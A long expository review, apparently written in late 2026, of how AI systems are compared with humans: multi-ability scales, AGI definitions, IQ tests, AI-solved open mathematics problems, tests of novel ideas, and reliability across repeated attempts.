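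A reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so models can't have passed them in any ordinary sense. The researchers replied that the result covers only closed questions in technical subjects, on which real experts did worse than the leading models. The reply is fair, but a single scale fits the results well only because the researchers left out the benchmarks that didn't fit it. When they kept every benchmark and gave experts full marks on tests where average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Missing data therefore mostly explains why those groups had ranked lower, but it can't explain why models failed tests that nearly everyone finds easy.

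### Four abilities instead of one

By the beginning of September 2026, the lab had replaced the single line with four abilities. It had also extended the human tiers to nine, including committees, whose members pool their answers, and two groups of high-school students. In simplified form, the score to expect from a test-taker on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Each θ is one of the test-taker's four abilities. Each a is a loading, which measures how much the benchmark depends on that ability. The difficulty, b, is the level that the weighted abilities are compared with. S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when the weighted abilities equal b. The guessing floor, g, is the score that pure guessing would earn.

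GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so its floor is 0.25. Domain experts scored 0.81, skilled generalists 0.22, and the best model 0.95. By the formula, the experts' weighted abilities exceed the bar by about 1.1 and the best model's by about 2.6. The generalists, who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, scored below the floor, which the formula doesn't predict for any set of abilities. They did worse than chance partly because the exam's makers had kept only questions that most outsiders got wrong. The generalists were far below the bar, but their score can't be used to estimate how far, because a schoolchild who guessed would have scored about as well.

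The formula adds the abilities, so strengths offset weaknesses. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all the relevant abilities at once, as in Kremer's model of production, but the calculation did not converge. They chose addition partly because its calculation worked, so their choice is weak evidence that minds combine abilities this way.

The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely.

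| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above all nine tiers |
| Agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below domain experts |
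| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old exams | Below people, but no leading model has taken the exams since mid-2024 |

The researchers tested the formula by predicting scores they had left out of the calculation. The four-ability version beat a single line by about 1,000 points on their measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 33. Most of that advantage remained when they dropped their extra assumptions about people and models. This is good evidence that one number does not describe people and models together.

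The models' lead in science is less impressive than it looks, because every model on that scale since 2023 ranks above the human tiers, including some that could not have done a scientist's job. The exams reward breadth of recall. On the chemistry part of WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons, chemists with doctorates scored 0.43 and the best model scored 0.81. The "domain expert" is also a different person for each subject, so that tier does not describe any actual person.

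The model has scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit so few scores equally well, and at first different runs found different abilities. The researchers made the results consistent by assuming that new AI models in a family are probably better than the ones they replace, and that a higher human tier is at least as good as a lower one on every ability. Because of the second assumption, the model can never rate a domain expert below a skilled generalist on any ability.

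The assumption about people is plausible, but because of it the model cannot be evidence for or against ranking people on one scale. Much of what the model appears to find also comes from this assumption. No domain expert or top performer in the data took any of the three puzzle sets that define fluid intelligence. Their lead over AI in fluid intelligence, and the forecast that models will catch up with domain experts in spring 2027, depend heavily on the assumed order. The data also contain no human scores for the three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities.

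Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four runs, the human tiers are much lower on agentic capabilities, where the best models would soon pass all of them, but the best models are still below the average human on fluid intelligence. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the data do not show whether the best AI models are better than an ordinary person at unfamiliar puzzles.

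### Rating the questions

Another way to compare people with models is to rate the questions they answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scales, each for a demand such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rated 16,108 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on each scale. On the knowledge scales, level 3 is what people learn in high school and level 5 is graduate study or beyond. A test-taker's ability on a scale is the level of question it answers correctly half the time, provided the question's other demands are lower.

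*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* used these scales to compare 21 models with 13- and 14-year-olds who had taken TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. During 2023 and 2024, the best models overtook a student at about the top fifth on every ability where the comparison was possible. Nearly all the trends rose in a straight line, but abilities would rise together in both the deep and the contingent world. The questions were text-only and none was rated above level 5, so the strongest models were scored on questions well within their reach.

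In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to define ability levels relative to everyone alive. If each level is ten times rarer than the one before, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2, and a question that one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they gave a language model the question, a description of the people who had attempted it and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the rate for humanity. Relative to people, AI models ranked higher on knowledge than on other abilities, which agrees with the four-ability model. But the method depends on a language model's guesses about billions of untested people, and *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* avoids it as too fragile.

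### Two definitions with ten abilities each

Some researchers have tried to define human-level AI by a profile of abilities instead of a position on a single scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a system AGI if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, each worth ten points, and measures them with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people.

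| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models. Long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one learns from recent experience, stayed at zero. An employee with this profile would write well and be excellent at maths, but by each morning would have forgotten everything colleagues taught him the day before. Later models may have improved on this, but GPT-5's profile is a clear dissociation, since few adults that good at maths are unable to form new memories.

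The total is harder to interpret than the profile. A system with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90%, which sounds nearly human, but it could never learn a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for 100%, so a system can't make up for a missing ability with strengths elsewhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that GPT-5 fails by this standard. It also points out that the definition leaves open whether a system may depend on a person to prompt it, which matters to anyone who wants to replace an employee. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim to measure the know-how that jobs require, and say that their score does not directly predict automation. So their definition is neither the average-worker standard nor the Einstein standard.

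Google DeepMind published its own list of ten abilities in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026): perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), problem solving, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 analysis that found three factors in language models. One of his 2026 co-authors is Shane Legg, whose formula with Marcus Hutter put every possible agent on a single scale.

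One proposal is to test a system on each faculty with private questions that it cannot have seen in training. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. Nobody has produced a full profile of a system yet, because there are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to build such tests.

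Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, takes the framework to mean that a system must at least match the median human on all ten faculties to count as AGI. The paper doesn't set a threshold for AGI. It describes a system above the median on all ten only as likely to do well in many real situations, and a system below it on even one as likely to struggle in some.

Most people would fail the average-worker standard if it required at least a median score on all ten faculties, though nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.6, roughly as broad abilities do in people, only about one adult in eight would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. An AI system that failed this version of the standard might still be able to do many jobs.

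Both definitions barely cover novelty and reliability. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list because it is hard to judge objectively, though they include some of the mental processes it uses. They treat a system's tendency to give different answers to the same question as uncertainty in the measurement, whereas an employer would call it a fault in the worker. They acknowledge that a system's score depends on its harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts, and they compare this to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

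### IQ tests

An IQ test seems to offer a ready-made scale, since its makers have already worked out how people's scores are spread. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study led by Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine. In it, 18 language models took a self-scoring IQ test from 1996 with 14 kinds of verbal, numerical and visual questions. The smallest models had estimated IQs of 89 to 110, and the largest 111 to 131. A person with an IQ of 131 scores higher than about 98% of people.

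The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. Every model scored zero in the sections on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern, and none solved more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles. These models are from the GPT-4 generation, so the figures no longer show what AI can do.

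Mitchell's warning about human exams applies here too. Someone with an IQ of 125 can almost certainly find a few hidden shapes, but none of these models could. The questions had also been in print for more than 25 years and may have been in some models' training data.

The best of these models did handle verbal problems about as well as a bright person. But their scores depended partly on the set-up, probably more than a person's score depends on mood. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had creative, precise and balanced modes, which used the same underlying software with different hidden instructions. The creative mode reached an estimated IQ of up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst.

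### Years from beginner to champion

Even if people and AI systems shared a scale, the average worker and Einstein could be close together on it, as in Yudkowsky's diagram, or far apart. AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several activities. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years from the level of a human beginner to playing better than any human. The same progress took about 38 years in draughts, ending in 1994 (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), and more than 30 years in Go, ending in 2017 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). AI Impacts also lists about twenty years for the computer game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level, and three years for classifying photographs, from the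 level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

For the games, these figures are hard to reconcile with a tiny gap. But they reflect the progress of an industry as well as the distance between minds, and that progress depends on how many people work on a problem and how fast their computers are. The people at the two ends of the human range also differ mainly in how much they have practiced. An average worker who had studied chess for ten years would be far ahead of a beginner. The diagram was about the design of brains, so testing it requires comparing people with equal training.

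The draughts figures are relevant to the other half of the diagram, the long stretch to the right of Einstein. Thirteen years after a machine overtook the best human, a program could play perfectly, so the human champion had been quite near the upper limit of ability in draughts. Ability in physics may have no such limit, and if it does, nobody knows where it is.

General-purpose models seem to be crossing the human range faster than the game programs did. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's single line, models go from the average human to the top performers in slightly less than five years, if the forecast for October 2027 is right. That line leaves out the benchmarks on which models were weakest compared with people, so five years is probably too short an estimate for general ability.

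### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, a user of the social network X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. In his view, AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He also said that he had won a bet against peers who disagreed with him.

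Other people then argued about what he had conceded. Some thought the diagram had only ever been about the huge space above Einstein, so the progress of chatbots had no bearing on it. Yudkowsky explained that he meant the time it takes AI to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. One critic, who had worked at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled a much stronger prediction, that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Even five years is slow compared with that prediction, though someone who remembers the diagram as a claim about decades of AI history could reasonably call five years fast.

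One defence of the diagram is that language models learn by imitating human writing, and the internet has many examples of ordinary people's thinking but very few of Einstein's. A model would therefore reach the ordinary level quickly and then slow down, even if the two minds were nearly identical in design. Another defence is that today's models make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge, and that adding knowledge raises performance only gradually. Either defence could be true, but both make the diagram a claim about some future kind of AI, so current systems can no longer be evidence for or against it.

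Evidence from people and animals avoids this problem, though there is little of it. In a 1960s psychology experiment, subjects had to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 attempts, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the children and the best humans (622 attempts) is slightly larger than the gap between the chimpanzees and the children (550), and much larger as a ratio (5.5 to 1 against 1.7 to 1). That contradicts the diagram, but comparing small children with the best performers mixes up age and talent, and this is one old experiment on one task.

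David Wechsler, the psychologist who designed the most widely used IQ tests, reported in 1935 that on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, the best person in a thousand was often only two or three times better than the worst. If that also holds for mental abilities, the human range is narrow. But if abilities multiply, as in Kremer's model, someone 2.5 times better at each of five abilities would achieve nearly a hundred times as much, so a narrow range is compatible with Einstein's large lead in physics.

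Almost everyone would fail the Einstein test, but this is poor evidence that human intelligence varies widely. Even if all human minds were nearly the same, almost nobody else could do the hardest thing a human has ever done.

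## Tests of whether AI systems produce new ideas

The least demanding way to produce a new idea is to solve an open problem that someone else posed, such as by proving a colleague's conjecture. Choosing a problem worth solving is harder. The hardest and rarest achievement is replacing the framework in which people pose their problems. Einstein did this when he stopped assuming that time is the same for everyone. AI systems have now solved many open problems, but there is little evidence that they can choose good problems and no clear evidence that they can replace a framework.

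### Wolf's argument

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the best-known reason to expect that AI would only solve problems posed by other people. He was replying in March 2025 to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf argues that Newton and Einstein were not scaled-up good students. He had been an excellent student, but found during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He says good students predict the answer the teacher wants, while discoverers often have to ask a question that everyone else thinks is silly or has not thought of. For example, biologists knew for years that bacteria use a system called CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses before anyone used it to edit genes.

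He argues that language models are like the good student. Developers train them to predict likely text and then to give answers that people approve of, so he expects a data centre full of "yes-men on servers". Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated the argument in June 2025 with a comparison to the board game Go. He said that mastering the game is impressive but inventing it was the bigger challenge, and that the scientific equivalent of inventing it is asking truly original questions.

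Wolf's explanation, which is based on how models are trained, is open to doubt. Developers now also train models by rewarding solutions that pass an automatic check, so a correct proof earns the reward even if its text would have seemed unlikely. This training can lead a model away from accepted views. But no program can check whether a question is good, so Wolf's conclusion may still hold for questions.

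Some people who replied to Wolf accepted much of his diagnosis. In *Artificial Iconoclasts*, Siegler suggests that AI may need a foil to supply the disagreement that an agreeable model does not. Another reply is that many great discoveries answered questions that were already famous. Physicists, for example, had worried about the ether for years before 1905. Good questions, like the important papers Simonton studied, may also come from producing a great many. An AI system can ask thousands of questions quickly, but someone has to pick out the good ones, and an expert might need months to find out whether a question leads anywhere.

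### Sixty-eight open problems

Until recently, the evidence that AI could solve open problems consisted mostly of announcements. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said that companies announced their successes but not their failures, and often left out the cost. He added that outsiders did not know how much mathematicians had helped or how much of a solution had already been published. In October 2025, for example, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

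*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to avoid most of these faults. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. From 652 still open in August 2026, he chose the 68 conjectures he thought most difficult and interesting. He included a conjecture only if a human's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

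A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works alone, without internet access, and gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Five models took the test. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Its third solution did not count because it cost $405 at the model's real prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

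That third solution concerned the first problem on Bloom's website, a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 has the same property, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The doubling sequence gives a fraction of one half, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

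The researchers then ran Astra again, less systematically and with larger budgets.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets with distinct totals) | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 (graphs that are nearly two-colourable) | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 (graphs that must contain every tree of a given size) | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 (how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller one) | Proved | 1 of 3 |
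| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 |

These attempts brought the total solved to five and cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. About 7% of all the attempts in the table succeeded. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, the probability of six successes out of six on problem 74 would have been less than one in a million. The chance of success therefore varied between problems. Astra could solve some nearly every time and a few only some of the time, and repeated attempts did not help with most of the rest.

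The score may understate what Astra can do, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The choice of problems also reflects Bloom's taste, and seven of them concern one favourite topic. He had previously criticised using his website to measure AI progress, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He made exceptions for three famous problems and called their solution a watershed.

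That result was soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, less than three months after the researchers chose them. Many came from a single release by OpenAI. These solutions are real progress, but they lack the benchmark's controls, because nobody outside the company knows what they cost or how many attempts failed. The same is true of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for not giving the total number of attempts.

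### The largest claims in mathematics

From July to November 2026, researchers at AI companies announced results on some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Three of the problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

| Claim | Date in 2026 | Checked by the end of November | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | 19 July | Explicit, so direct calculation can settle it | An account of how much the human contributed |
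| Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean accepts the proof | Match between the Lean code and the paper; Clay's review |
| 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | 6 October | Lean accepts many of the proofs | Checks on the others |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Five physicists accept the Lean version | The written proof, which OpenAI has not published |
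| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean's developers certify the statement and the proof | A version that people can read |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down, without an outside force | 20 November | Nothing, outside the team | Numerical data for one key step |

According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a map moves the points of space by polynomial formulas and changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample would be a map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Such a map is hard to find, but a computer can check one in moments. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented one and said that he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5.

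The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would stop describing it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up.

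A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. The agents did the mathematics, but OpenAI's researchers decided what to work on and when to change direction. They picked the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they gave the versions to be proved and the versions to be disproved to separate groups. When other agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from the other problems and showed them the solution. They also passed useful findings from one group to another.

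A Lean check shows only that the code proves the statement written in it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its paper. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Clay Institute has said that the question has "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but its rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians.

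The 722 manuscripts are harder to assess because there are so many. OpenAI said that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. One result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The company kept its 1,147-page proof private and asked five physicists to examine the result. They accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, but they do not claim to understand the written proof fully. The result covers only half of the prize problem.

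Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is the most famous and the strangest result. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One team has since compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and also called it correct (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026). After these checks it is hard to see how the theorem could be false, but no human has read the whole argument.

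### How new the ideas are

An AI system that solves an open problem has produced a new result, but not necessarily a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts can need a long time to tell whether a solution relies on such a change or on a new idea.

Experts have so far found many familiar ideas in the AI proofs. One of the October manuscripts proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had not had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who co-wrote the problem's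 official statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). He guesses that the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is "pretty far off".

If Witten is right, AI's contribution in that case was mostly persistence and the ability to handle a very long argument. Both are valuable and uncommon, and a human who had finished Balaban's programme would have become famous, but finishing a programme is a different achievement from starting one.

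The Riemann proof may be an exception. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or an unexpected connection found between two areas. This proof looked completely different to Keating at first glance. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares it to move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 and which baffled professional Go players but turned out to be excellent. Wolf had already dismissed that comparison in his essay, arguing that even a brilliant move answers a question set by the rules of the game.

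Nobody can settle this yet because nobody can follow the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one expert who thought Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Alessandro Masullo wrote a rival draft of more than 900 pages without AI, but it still has gaps. If he can fill them, he will have shown that a person can also prove the hypothesis without AI.

It is also unclear who came up with the ideas in the Riemann proof. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof, unlike other recent AI results, required the expertise of the human guiding it. Alpöge, who worked with Claude for months, had won a major prize for young mathematicians and had said after college that he dreamed of solving this problem. Yet he credits Claude with specific steps, such as choosing the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts, and admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics,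 according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Perhaps neither could have done it alone, in which case the proof is evidence of what the two can do together and weaker evidence of where Claude would stand on any scale of intelligence.

People chose every problem in these examples, so none of them tests whether an AI system can choose a good one. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their benchmark has the same limitation. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" (intermediate results on the way to a theorem) "is often much more difficult than proving them".

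Litt's remark supports Wolf less than it seems to. The Navier–Stokes proof was long, and nobody gave OpenAI's agents a list of lemmas, so they had to decide what to prove along the way by posing many small questions and choosing the useful ones. The agents therefore already have some ability to ask good questions within a problem. Choosing a problem with no theorem to aim for might take more of the same ability, or something else, such as a sense of what other people would find interesting.

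### Results in the sciences

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check the answers. A biologist with a new hypothesis has to test it with an experiment, which may take months and give ambiguous results.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings contained the decisive idea, Claude did not supply the novelty, though it may still have done useful work. In a similar dispute over fluids, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related equations with Alpöge, asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the two had kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denied it and said that an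 internal investigation had found no influence. Because ideas can now reach a model through its users as well as through published text, it is very hard for outsiders to trace credit.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided part of this problem by using research questions from AI papers that had not yet been published. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on two such questions, and the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. The agents could build and run experiments but could not produce research that specialists accepted. Few human researchers would show this gap, because people who can do all the engineering have usually learned some judgement too. But the test covered only two questions, and authors who have spent months on their own answer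 may judge other answers harshly.

### Research ideas from models and experts

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 experts in language technology to write one research idea each and had a language model produce ideas on the same topics. Then 79 expert reviewers scored both sets without knowing which ideas came from the model. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the experts' 4.84, but the model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility. The model also tended to repeat itself when asked for many ideas, so more attempts would have helped it less than they would help a person whose ideas vary.

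The experts wrote their ideas for a study and probably saved their best ones for themselves. A more serious problem is that an idea can look original on paper but turn out to be useless. The same three researchers tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human or an AI system. Each spent over 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers judged the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, even for novelty, and the AI advantage disappeared or reversed.

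In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research proposals that AI had written. The experts found that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers in the earlier studies had no special reason to look for sources, so they may have mistaken unfamiliar ideas for new ones.

All three studies used models that are now old, and they covered only AI research, so their results don't show how good current systems' ideas are. But the method can be reused, and the drop between proposal and finished work is a reason to be wary of any test that asks people only to rate ideas.

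### Running the Einstein test

An Einstein test would need a model trained from scratch on text written no later than 1911, since a present-day model was trained on thousands of accounts of general relativity and no method reliably removes that knowledge. Testers would then ask the model for a theory of gravity. They could easily recognise success, because the theory should explain why Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and it should predict that starlight passing the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds.

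The degree of novelty a test measures depends on how the question is worded. If the testers ask the model to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, they have given it the new framework and left it only the mathematics. If they tell it about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit and ask for an explanation, they have chosen the problem for it. To test for everything Einstein did, they would have to ask something like "What is wrong with physics?" and see whether the model raised gravity.

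The cutoff date matters as much. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light, though by only half the right amount. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry in 1908. A model with all this in its training text would start with much of Einstein's own reasoning. The variant with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the goal is a cleaner test, because Einstein had published almost nothing by then.

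Testers could also fool themselves by asking the model too many times. If it produced a million theories and one of them was right, a tester who knew the answer could pick it out, but a physicist in 1911 could not have. The model should therefore have to choose its best theory itself, or at least a short list. Developers who know the answer might also adjust the training until the model produces the right theory, without showing it that theory.

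Leakage of later knowledge is the most serious difficulty. Old books have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. If 1% of ten million documents are dated too early and a filter catches 99.9% of those, a hundred still get through. A single popular physics book from the 1920s among them could contain the answer, and a pass would then not show that the system had produced the idea itself.

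A failure would also be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model today, and little of it is worked solutions to problems. A model could fail because it had too little training text to reason well, and that failure would not show whether a stronger model could make the jump that Zahavy considers impossible.

The trials so far have run into both difficulties. In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents with anachronisms, but the model still knew some things about the Second World War and its aftermath. They also used a present-day Claude model to help teach it to hold a conversation, which could also have introduced modern habits. The model could write simple computer programs after seeing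 a few examples, though no programming language existed when its training texts were written. It mostly made small changes to the examples, and in one case it worked out how to undo a cipher by changing a plus to a minus. It was much worse at programming than a model of the same design trained on modern text.

Michael Hla (2026) came closer to an Einstein test in *Machina Mirabilis*. He trained a much smaller model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Most of its answers made little sense, but a few contained something like the right idea, such as light coming in definite quantities of energy. These few answers are weak evidence, because Hla knew what to look for and a model that produces many vague sentences about light and energy will sometimes produce a good one by chance.

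Neither model is nearly as capable as the systems that solved Erdős's problems, so their failures are weak evidence against Hassabis's idea or for Zahavy's. The open problems have an advantage as tests because nobody knew the answers in August 2026, which meant no filter had to keep them out of the training text. A fair test of framework-breaking would also need an answer that nobody knew, and it would have to wait until an AI system proposed a new theory and experiments supported it.

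## Tests of whether AI systems succeed consistently

GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about sets with distinct totals in two of its four attempts. A computer can check the proof, so the two failed attempts cost only money, but a pharmacist who filled only half her prescriptions correctly would soon kill someone. Errors do harm in much other paid work too, so meeting the average-worker standard depends heavily on reliability.

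An average score is a poor measure of reliability. A reliable system should be consistent, getting the same result when it repeats a task. It should be robust, getting the same result when a task is reworded but its meaning stays the same. And it should be predictable, giving some warning when it is likely to fail. A system can have some of these qualities and still perform badly, since one that fails every task is consistent.

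### Repeated attempts

*τ-bench* (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as customer-service agents for an imaginary online shop, with another model playing the customer. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than 25% of them. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). If it had always succeeded or always failed at each task, the figure would have stayed at 61%. GPT-4o was evidently dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

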